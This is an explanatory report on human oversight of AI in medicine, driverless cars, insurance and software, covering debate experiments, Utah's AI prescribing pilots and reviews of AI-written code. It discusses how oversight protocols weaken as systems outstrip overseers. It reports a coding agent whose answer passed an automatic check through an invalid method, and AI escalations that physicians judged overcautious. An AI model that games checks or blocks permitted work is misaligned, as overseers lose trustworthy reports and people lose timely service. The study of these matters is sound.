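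The order of events also mattered. When physicians saw the AI's answer and written explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. Asking overseers to commit to an answer first is a simple protection, but it requires them to repeat much of the work. In Google's study, the overseers saw g-AMIE's diagnosis along with the transcript, and any time they saved on each case came from having that material to start with.

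### When experts overrule a more accurate system

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions before seeing an AI system's answers and the textbook and guideline passages it cited as support. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

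Physicians were more likely to abandon a correct answer when the AI's citations seemed to support its wrong one. In 48 cases, a physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. A cited passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without showing that the AI's answer is correct. These are small numbers, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so harder questions might explain some of the difference.

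The published counts also show that the AI alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), more often than the physicians were with its help. The physicians avoided 31 of the AI's 92 errors but were wrong 67 times when the AI was right. Overseers who avoid and add errors at these rates reduce the total only if the AI is wrong more than about 24% of the time, according to the break-even formula.

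Physician oversight might well help in a clinic. The questions came from public collections, so the AI model may have seen some of them in training. On case reports published after its training ended, the same model with the same kind of search tool was right only 62% of the time. That figure is not directly comparable with its score on the public questions, because the model had to write its own diagnosis, which is harder than choosing from a list. But if the physicians caught and overruled answers on such cases at the same rates as before, their oversight would help.

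Other research suggests the value of oversight depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, cite an analysis of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes three randomized trials of physicians using language models, none of which showed that physicians with AI did better than AI alone.

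Experts may be part of the reason. Medical Economics reports that people often override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and that highly trained experts do so the most. The knowledge and confidence that help a physician reject a wrong diagnosis can also lead them to reject a correct one. An organization that chooses overseers should therefore test them on both correct and incorrect AI output, because someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of AI mistakes.

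A physician who lowers average accuracy could still prevent more harm than they cause if the errors they catch are the dangerous ones.

### Can a debate replace expertise?

As AI systems improve, more overseers will know less than the system they check. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two copies of an AI system argue for opposite answers while a person judges. The judge may not be able to find the flaw in a false argument, but the opposing AI can point it out. This works only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood.

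Early experiments created a gap in knowledge by letting the debaters, but not the judge, read a passage. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that people judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser, which the researchers had assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges, and that optimizing the debaters for persuasiveness made the judges more accurate. When judges heard from a single adviser instead, they agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate.

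In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on tasks where no text was hidden from the judge, using weaker AI models as judges. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. This suggests that the earlier debates helped mainly by giving judges facts they lacked, since a debater who could see the hidden text could quote the sentence that settled the question. A physician overseeing a diagnostic system may have the whole patient record and still interpret it less well than the system does, and quoting the record to the physician would not correct that.

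*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people without hiding a text from them. The 507 participants were not experts in the topics, which included supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

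| Type of help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single AI adviser, assigned the wrong side half the time | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% (not significant) |
| Debate, then a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The debate clearly moved people toward the truth, but the judges started out less accurate than guessing, which would be right half the time. That may have been chance, since the researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with the correct general belief about the topic. After the debate, they were only about eight points better than guessing. They also did nine points better than people who had a single adviser, but with an average of about 100 participants per experiment, that difference could be chance. The weighted vote did best, but at 65.3% accuracy it would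 still be wrong about a third of the time.

Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges. GPT-5.2 was right 84.8% of the time before any debate and 90.4% afterwards, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. A non-expert would therefore have done much better by asking GPT-5.2 than by judging a debate. But they would be trusting one AI system to check another, and both may miss the same errors.

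### Help with checking an AI that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues studied an AI that people know to be right most of the time, which is more realistic than an adviser that argues for the wrong side half the time. They gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, so anyone who accepted all its answers would score 75%. Everyone could discuss the questions with GPT-4, and half the people first read its arguments for both possible answers.

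Reading both sides made people more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong but not overall, presumably because it also led some people away from correct answers.

In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online, some with guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong, and the guidance did not help overall. Overseers who look up a claim may think they have verified it when they have only found material that agrees with it.

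These results are less encouraging than those of a 2022 experiment, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a chatbot did better than people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and suggest that people may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. On factual questions, those who discussed the answer for more than one turn were less likely to get it right, although harder questions may also have led to longer discussions. If Recchia and colleagues are right, the benefit came from people knowing things the chatbot didn't, and it will shrink as AI systems learn more.

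*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability between an overseer and the system it oversees grows. AI models played both roles in four games: a debate, the party game Mafia, a contest to hide harmful code, and a war game. The researchers expressed the gap in Elo ratings, which come from chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should score about 10 points in every 11 games. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate worked best of the four at a given gap, but in every game the overseer succeeded less often as the other system got stronger. The exact rates may not apply to people, but a company that has shown that its overseers can check one model would still need to test them again on the next.

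### Ratio and authority in these experiments

None of these experiments varied how many AI systems one person oversees, or compared people who could override the system with people who could not. The overseers usually worked on one case at a time, and some had more time than they would at work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) gave inexperienced reviewers up to ten minutes per court case, while court staff typically spend about four. The closest evidence on how many systems one person can oversee still comes from research on people who supervise several drones, robots or coding agents.

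Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) describe a heavier workload in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. They asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Faas and colleagues list the power to intervene among the conditions for effective oversight, but did not test what happens without it.

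Researchers could adapt Google's design to test both. They could randomly assign physicians to review cases from one, two or four AI interviewers at once, with a fixed time limit and some planted errors, and let half of the physicians in each group call the patient before deciding. Such an experiment would be far smaller than the hospital studies, because researchers can plant as many errors as they need instead of waiting for rare ones. If the share of errors caught fell from 60% to 45%, researchers would need about 170 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If each physician reviewed ten planted errors, each group would need 17 physicians, or somewhat more because one physician's decisions tend to resemble each other.

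## Physician review of AI prescribing in Utah

Since January 2026, an AI system in Utah has been renewing patients' prescriptions while physicians check its decisions. The state gave the system's maker, Doctronic, a temporary exemption from its rules on who may prescribe. Federal law technically doesn't allow AI to prescribe either, but the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). If the results are good, physicians will check less and less of the system's work, so Utah has to decide how many reviewed cases are enough.

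A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The AI looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network with records of the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks the patient how well the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and lab tests. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the AI approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. The AI cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It could originally renew 192 drugs, including vitamins, antidepressants and blood thinners.

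### Three phases of review

The rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
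| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state has since changed the first threshold, which was originally 250 prescriptions across all drugs. Each group of medications now needs 250 filled prescriptions and state approval before it can move to phase 2, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase 2. The agreement requires physicians to review every phase 2 case, so the 10% figure probably comes from phase 3.

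Counting by group is a clear improvement, because under the old rule blood thinners could have reached phase 2 after a few cases if enough people had renewed allergy tablets. If the new groups match the nine drug classes in the original list, physicians will check at least 2,250 renewals before release.

Reviewing drugs as a group can still miss a dangerous one. The cardiovascular class had more than 40 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would average about six for each. The new rule also counts prescriptions instead of patients. Fierce Healthcare reports that many patients come back for a second or third prescription. If 250 prescriptions came from 125 people, they would be weaker evidence than 250 from different people.

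### The first five months

Utah published results from the first five months in May 2026.

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests |
| First physician agreed | 91% of recommended renewals |
| First or second physician agreed | 97% of recommended renewals |
| AI passed the case to a physician | 28% of requests |
| Physician thought this was overly cautious | 31% of clinical escalations |

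Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The precision of the 91% depends heavily on that number. If there were 250 requests, for example, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals, and the 91% could easily be off by four percentage points in either direction. Neither physician would have found the renewal appropriate in about five of those 180 cases.

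When the first physician didn't agree, it was because they wanted more information, such as a lab result. A second physician then looked at the case and sided with the AI about two thirds of the time.

The 97% figure somewhat overstates physicians' agreement with the AI. The second physician checked only the cases that the first had questioned, which could only raise the agreement rate. If a second physician had also checked the renewals that the first approved and questioned 5% of them, both physicians would have supported about 86% of the AI's recommendations.

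If the escalation figures cover every case the AI passed to a physician, physicians agreed with about 85% of all its decisions. Most of the overcautious mistakes took up a few minutes of a physician's time and caused a patient some delay, which is much better than renewing a harmful drug. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests. The state is less eager to do so and called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

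### Why agreement is not evidence about patients

The reviewing physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI missed something, they could easily miss it too.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that a full medical record may contain but a record of dispensed drugs lacks, including blood test trends, blood pressure readings and hospital discharge notes. Suppose a patient takes metformin for diabetes and their kidneys have started to fail, but they feel well and don't mention a recent blood test. The AI recommends renewal, and the physician reads the same interview and agrees. The case counts as a success in the agreement rate, even though the drug may now be dangerous for this patient.

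The physicians also knew what the AI had recommended, so automation bias may have raised the agreement rate. Utah could test for this by having some physicians decide before they see the AI's recommendation, and by adding a few cases with planted errors.

Two physicians can independently agree and both be wrong about what will happen to a patient, so somebody has to follow patients after the renewal to find out. About three months into the pilot, the state reported on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had also rated the cases where physicians disagreed with its system, and put none above "minor-to-moderate risk". This is mildly reassuring, but a patient who collapses two months after a renewal may go to a hospital that doesn't know an AI system was involved.

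The same page acknowledges that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The benefits could be large if patients would otherwise run out of medicine. A good study would randomly offer some patients AI renewal and leave others with the usual process, then compare missed doses, abnormal blood tests and hospital stays over the next six months.

### What 250 reviewed cases can show

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small p, that gives:

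p ≈ 3/n

This "rule of three" gives an upper limit at 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower.

| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors per 10,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Phase 1 can therefore reveal a system that often makes serious mistakes, but it can't show that serious mistakes are rare. If the AI made one serious mistake in every 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78% chance of finding none in 250 cases. A 1.2% error rate might be tolerable for an allergy tablet, but it would be alarming for a blood thinner.

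The table also assumes that physicians recognize every serious error. If they recognize only 60%, the limits rise to 2% after 250 cases and 0.5% after 1,000. Errors that depend on a missing lab result may be nearly impossible for them to recognize, in which case more reviews of the same kind would hardly help.

If Doctronic tunes its system to approve more requests, the earlier reviews would be evidence about the old version, and the new approvals would come from cases that version had classified as too risky. The agreement's description of the phases doesn't require the count of reviews to restart after an update. Michelle Mello, a Stanford researcher quoted by TechTarget, warns that vendors may be able to make significant changes with less scrutiny than the first version received.

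Sampling protects few individual patients, as the EDPS warned, and a small sample in phase 3 could also miss a problem for a month or more. Suppose the AI handles 10,000 renewals a month and makes serious errors in 30 of them. A 5% sample would contain one or two of these on average, and none about a fifth of the time. A 10% sample would contain three on average.

### Who can stop a renewal

In phase 1, no renewal reaches the pharmacy without a physician's approval. In phase 2, the review happens after the AI issues the prescription, so a reviewer who finds a mistake has to reach the patient or the pharmacy in time. The state says this review must happen soon after the prescription is issued, which may be fast enough to correct many errors. The agreement does not limit how many renewals one physician may review in a day.

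The reviewers may be conscientious, but they work for Doctronic, and frequent disagreement with the AI could delay the company's move to the next phase. The state says a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases to physicians. That is hard to believe for the later phases, when each case the AI settles alone saves the company a physician's time.

Pharmacists are a more independent check. They can see when an AI system issued a renewal and can send any they doubt to a physician. But that physician also works for Doctronic, and a pharmacist usually has no more access to lab results than the AI does. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and the state can end the pilot at any time for any reason.

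According to the state's FAQ, every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, so an accountable practitioner is behind each one. The agreement weakens this accountability because the state will not discipline a Doctronic clinician merely for being the named prescriber, provided the clinician has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. In the later phases, the patient may get the drug before the named physician has looked at the case.

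Patients can still sue. But in May the state found that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The state proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the limit for AI renewals. The correction is important because a company that pays for its mistakes has more reason to look for them.

### The medical board's call for suspension

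On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board objected that it had heard about the agreement only once the system was live. It also argued that a refill is a medical decision, because someone has to check the dose, side effects and interactions each time, or patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians raised a similar concern about renewals without a physician's review at the time, since a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

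The state declined the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials wrote that physicians were reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. They invited the board to look at the data and comment on future proposals.

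The reply is a good argument against an emergency suspension in phase 1, but a weaker answer to the board's main concern, because phases 2 and 3 would allow what the board objects to. The officials also wrote that the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care", which they could not know without following patients.

The state made a stronger case in its May memorandum by comparing the AI with how renewals usually work. Clinicians often approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. The memorandum also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, although easier renewals could prevent only some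 of those deaths.

The memorandum says the comparison is imperfect because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency physician can examine them. Missing records also matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. The memorandum recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or have a free video appointment, but let them refuse both. The option to refuse keeps the service open to people without a regular doctor, who may benefit most, although the AI has the least information about them.

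The state did not suspend the pilot as the board wanted, but it set up a joint working group with the board and removed the heart rhythm drug flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from the pilot's drug list. The memorandum also proposed that patients on three blood thinners see a physician after about 90 days and then twice a year, with current lab results on file. This is hard to reconcile with its statement elsewhere that the list already excluded drugs that need routine lab monitoring. The board appears to have been right that some of these renewals were less routine than they looked.

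### The pilots added by October 2026

According to Fierce Healthcare, Doctronic's pilot was still in phase 1 seven months into the partnership. Its first term ran until October 2026, and extending it required a new decision by the state.

Utah has also approved other companies. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric drugs, and the Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI to pass the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or signs of mania. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in October the state announced three more pilots, which could eventually provide care without human review. August AI will renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor therapy for women, and Nolla Health will write first-time prescriptions for acne. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI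 in Oncology, 2026) reported on October 8 that August AI and Expect Fitness had not started their pilots.

| Pilot | Review before release | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | 250 prescriptions per medication group | 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health, psychiatric renewals | 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement, then monthly samples |
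| August AI, renewals | Every renewal in the first phase | Lighter review once it meets its benchmarks |
| Nolla Health, new acne prescriptions | 100 patients | 500 patients, then weekly samples |

Legion's agreement with Utah sets a minimum rate at which reviewers must agree with the AI. Doctronic's lists the rate as a benchmark but gives no number. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of Legion's minimum, and its 97% would also fall short. A minimum is useful because it prevents a company from advancing just by completing enough cases, but it counts all disagreements equally. Legion could pass its first stage with four disagreements in 250 cases, whether they concerned paperwork or a patient in danger.

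Nolla's AI has a harder job because it must diagnose the patient before it prescribes. The *BMJ* review's caution about letting physician assistants assess undiagnosed patients seems reasonable here too. Utah has limited the possible harm by allowing only creams and other topical drugs and excluding minors, people with severe acne, and anyone pregnant or breastfeeding. Still, even if 100 patients are treated without a serious error, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 3%. A reviewer working from photographs may also find it hard to recognize a rash that isn't acne, or a skin cancer that the patient takes for a pimple.

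Accounts of Nolla's review differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician approving each prescription in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. The state's FAQ describes two independent physicians in the first stage, weekly reviews in the second and monthly audits of at least 10% of cases in the third. Two physicians who each check every case would be a better test than Doctronic's arrangement, in which the second physician sees only disputed renewals. According to the FAQ, the company must also report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, which automatically brings back physician review of every case. The state can therefore act on one serious injury without waiting for a statistical pattern.

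The state has also started an independent review of Doctronic's results, and in October it announced outside evaluators for the program. According to the FAQ, technical firms and academic health organizations will examine the AI systems' decision logs and try to break the systems' safeguards. These evaluators have less reason than the companies' physicians to overlook a mistake. But an evaluator who reads only the logs will miss the kidney problem that the AI and the physician missed. To find it, the evaluator would need the patient's lab results and hospital records from the months after the renewal.

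## Oversight of AI in cars, insurance, software and clinics

In the first phase of Utah's pilot, a physician checks every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Nobody could check a driverless car's decisions that way, because the car may have to brake within a fraction of a second. Companies that run these cars let the software drive and employ people at remote centers to respond to its queries.

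### What remote agents do for driverless cars

Seven companies described this work in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the remote staff of Aurora, a driverless truck company, to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers.

In February 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 3,000 cars and about 70 remote agents on duty at any time, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per agent, while Medicare lets an anesthesiologist direct at most four cases at once. Waymo's ratio has probably changed since, because the company was expanding to 15 US cities by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

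When a Waymo car encounters something ambiguous, it sends a question to the company's human agents, and whichever qualified agent is free answers, usually within seconds. The agents do not watch the cars. An agent might check whether a passenger has left the car dirty or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime, and Waymo says the car usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. The car can also reject the advice or delay acting on it. In one case Waymo describes, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that route.

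Agents take classes, practice on recordings of real events and work under supervision. They must pass a test for each type of request before handling it alone, and they recertify every six months. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification at once and has to retrain. About half of the agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driver's licenses. A more experienced team in the United States deals with collisions and the police.

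Both this training and the job are narrow. Most people who drive can tell whether a road is closed, so agents may not need much more expertise than that. But they have very little authority. They cannot steer or brake, and cannot prevent a crash that the car fails to foresee. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an agent called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents. The student had minor injuries.

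The other companies gave Markey similar answers, except for Tesla:

| Company | What remote staff may do | Qualifications and training |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | US license, five years of driving, supervised practice |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a maneuver | US license, simulations, supervised work with vehicles |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | About 60 days of training |
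| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | US license, clean driving record, qualification program |
| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path or, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | US license for at least three years, classroom and behind-the-wheel training |
| Waymo | Give information and suggest a path | US or Philippine license, a test for each type of request |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Driver's license, training that meets California's rules |

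Tesla's staff have the most authority. They can move a car stuck in a dangerous place without waiting for someone to reach it, but direct control also makes video delays more dangerous. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car travels about four feet in that time.

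The senator's office also criticizes Waymo because signals take 250 milliseconds to reach its overseas agents and only 150 to reach those in the United States. The extra tenth of a second matters much less for advice than for driving, because an agent needs seconds to look at the scene and answer. Waiting for a free agent could add a much longer delay.

### Why a ratio of 1:43 says little by itself

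All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles send requests for help. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can tell whether one agent for 43 cars is too few.

Suppose each request takes an agent 30 seconds. If each car asks for help once every two hours, an agent with 43 cars is busy about 18% of the time. If each car asks five times an hour, the same agent would have to work 107 minutes in every hour. A 1:43 ratio can therefore be manageable or impossible, depending on how often the cars ask for help. The fan-out formula implies the same, since it depends on how long a robot can go without help.

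Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars often request help when they could safely continue without it. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much work the agents have. Waymo could show this by publishing how many requests agents actually handle and how long cars wait, but it regards these figures as trade secrets. In the same letter, it also calls its ratio of agents to vehicles confidential, although it gives both numbers needed to calculate it.

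Even when cars need little human help on average, requests can peak at dangerous levels. In December 2025 a power failure darkened traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a human agent that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the blackout, but so many requested help at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion.

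Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research center on internet law. An agent who treats each car as a separate problem may then send a car instructions it cannot follow until somebody moves the one in front.

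When a single event like the blackout affects many cars at once, a plan for taking cars off the road early would probably help more than a few extra agents. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary, which in effect lowers the number of cars per agent when demand for help rises.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's system prompted a remote assistance agent in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the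 bus, and there was no crash. The investigation is still preliminary.

The car had acted correctly before it queried the overseer, whose answer led it to commit a violation. Without an overseer, the car might have stayed where it was.

This case also shows a limit of letting the car reject bad advice. That protects people when the car can detect that the advice is wrong, as with the cyclist. But a car requests help when its own assessment is uncertain, so it may have little basis for rejecting the answer on that point. An agent who cannot steer the car can therefore still determine what it does.

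Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driver's license. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff probably doesn't explain the mistake. The agent may have misread the image or answered too quickly. Waymo could reduce the risk by keeping the car stopped until two agents agree that a possible school bus is not loading children. This would cause delays, but they would be much less harmful than hitting a child.

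Authority is the weakest of the three elements in Waymo's arrangement, although the ratio was the problem during the blackout. The company reports that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had in the same areas. That figure measures the cars and agents together. None of the letters gives the share of agents' answers that are wrong, so nobody can tell how much of the safety comes from human oversight.

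### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

In March 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the overseers at Cigna, a large American health insurer, were physicians who had the formal power to decide each case but hardly looked at the claims. A program called PxDx compared the test or treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If they did not match, a physician signed the denial.

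Over two months in 2022, Cigna's physicians denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours, whereas spending two minutes per claim would have taken 10,000. A former Cigna physician told the reporters that physicians could submit 50 denials in ten seconds, so they were clearly not reading the patients' records.

One of the patients, a physician, had a blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay $350 for the test, saying it was not medically necessary. He appealed, and an outside reviewer eventually sided with him.

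Cigna replied that the reports mischaracterized PxDx. It said the program was simple code-matching software and not AI, that it sped up payments to physicians, and that nobody was refused care, since the review took place after treatment. These are fair points, and matching codes may well give the right answer for most cheap, routine tests. But a patient can still get the bill for a test they have already had, and may avoid the next one. Cigna also didn't explain what the physician's signature added if the program had in effect already decided.

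The physicians had relevant expertise, though not necessarily in the specialty concerned. Their authority was the weakest element, because they had almost no time to use it.

The reporters measured how long the decisions took, not how many were wrong. Appeals would be a poor measure of errors, since an internal Cigna document estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. As with malpractice claims, most mistakes would not show up.

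Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and let others go ahead, including ones based on insurance plans that said a medical director would decide what was medically necessary.

Since January 2025, California has barred insurers from leaving denials based on medical necessity to AI, and has required a physician or another qualified professional to make them. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgment. Neither law sets a minimum review time, so an insurer could still have a physician sign denials too quickly to judge them. Regulators could check for this by requesting the kind of records that revealed the 1.2 seconds.

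### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Programmers who review AI-written code usually have the skill to judge it and the power to refuse it, but they struggle with its volume. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

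The company reached the goal after ten months. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and by the end about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and estimate that AI use raised output by about half. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, so they cannot tell how much of it AI caused.

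The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold because the company also had more active developers. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company relied increasingly on AI to do the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
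| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests even though the percentage with comments fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. In both periods, about half of all pull requests got a human approval with no comment. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the records don't show which ones.

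The supervision ratio was the weakest element here. He and colleagues found that developers gained about equally from AI whatever their seniority. Senior engineers are therefore producing more code too, so an organization cannot expect them to have spare time for review.

### Do reverted changes capture the errors that matter?

He and colleagues measured quality mainly by how often developers reverted a change, or undid it after it had been added to the code. The share of pull requests that were reversions fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because reversions would probably have risen if AI had filled the product with code that visibly broke it.

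But developers revert a change only if somebody notices the problem and traces it to that change. Suppose a change lets one customer open another customer's invoices by altering a number in a web address. The page otherwise works normally, so the flaw could go unnoticed for a year. By then, too much other code will probably depend on the change to undo it, so a developer will write a new fix and the flaw won't be counted as a reversion.

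Less human review could even make the reversion rate look better, since fewer people would read the code closely enough to spot subtle mistakes. The rate can also fall while the number of reversions rises. At April 2026 levels of AI use, reversions per developer had risen 1.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Customers are affected by the number of failures, not the percentage, so they could still have more trouble.

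Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than any other kind of change that He and colleagues report, and this may be a warning sign. The developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been fixing new ones. He and colleagues could not tell which, and they acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

The company could find out more by randomly assigning some low-risk pull requests to careful human review and the rest to automated review alone. It could then compare security flaws and outages from the two groups over the following year. Without random assignment, the comparison would mislead, because people probably choose to review the more dangerous changes.

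### What biologists could see in an agent's work

Scientific code can run without errors and still produce a plausible number by an invalid method, so running it is a weaker check than it is in ordinary programming. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh report fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists were testing coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks.

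In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It was supposed to average the speed of each fly and then average across the flies. Its answer fell within the range that the scientists had set as correct, so it would have passed an automatic check. When the scientists checked its method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group.

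The answer was right by luck. If five flies had average speeds of 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 millimeters per second, the group average would be 10, and an agent that picked the third fly would get it exactly right. If it picked the fifth fly next time, its answer would be 40% too high. A biologist knows that flies vary and that one cannot represent the group, but this knowledge was useful only because somebody looked at the procedure. Checking the procedure would be even more important in real research, where there would be no known answer to compare with.

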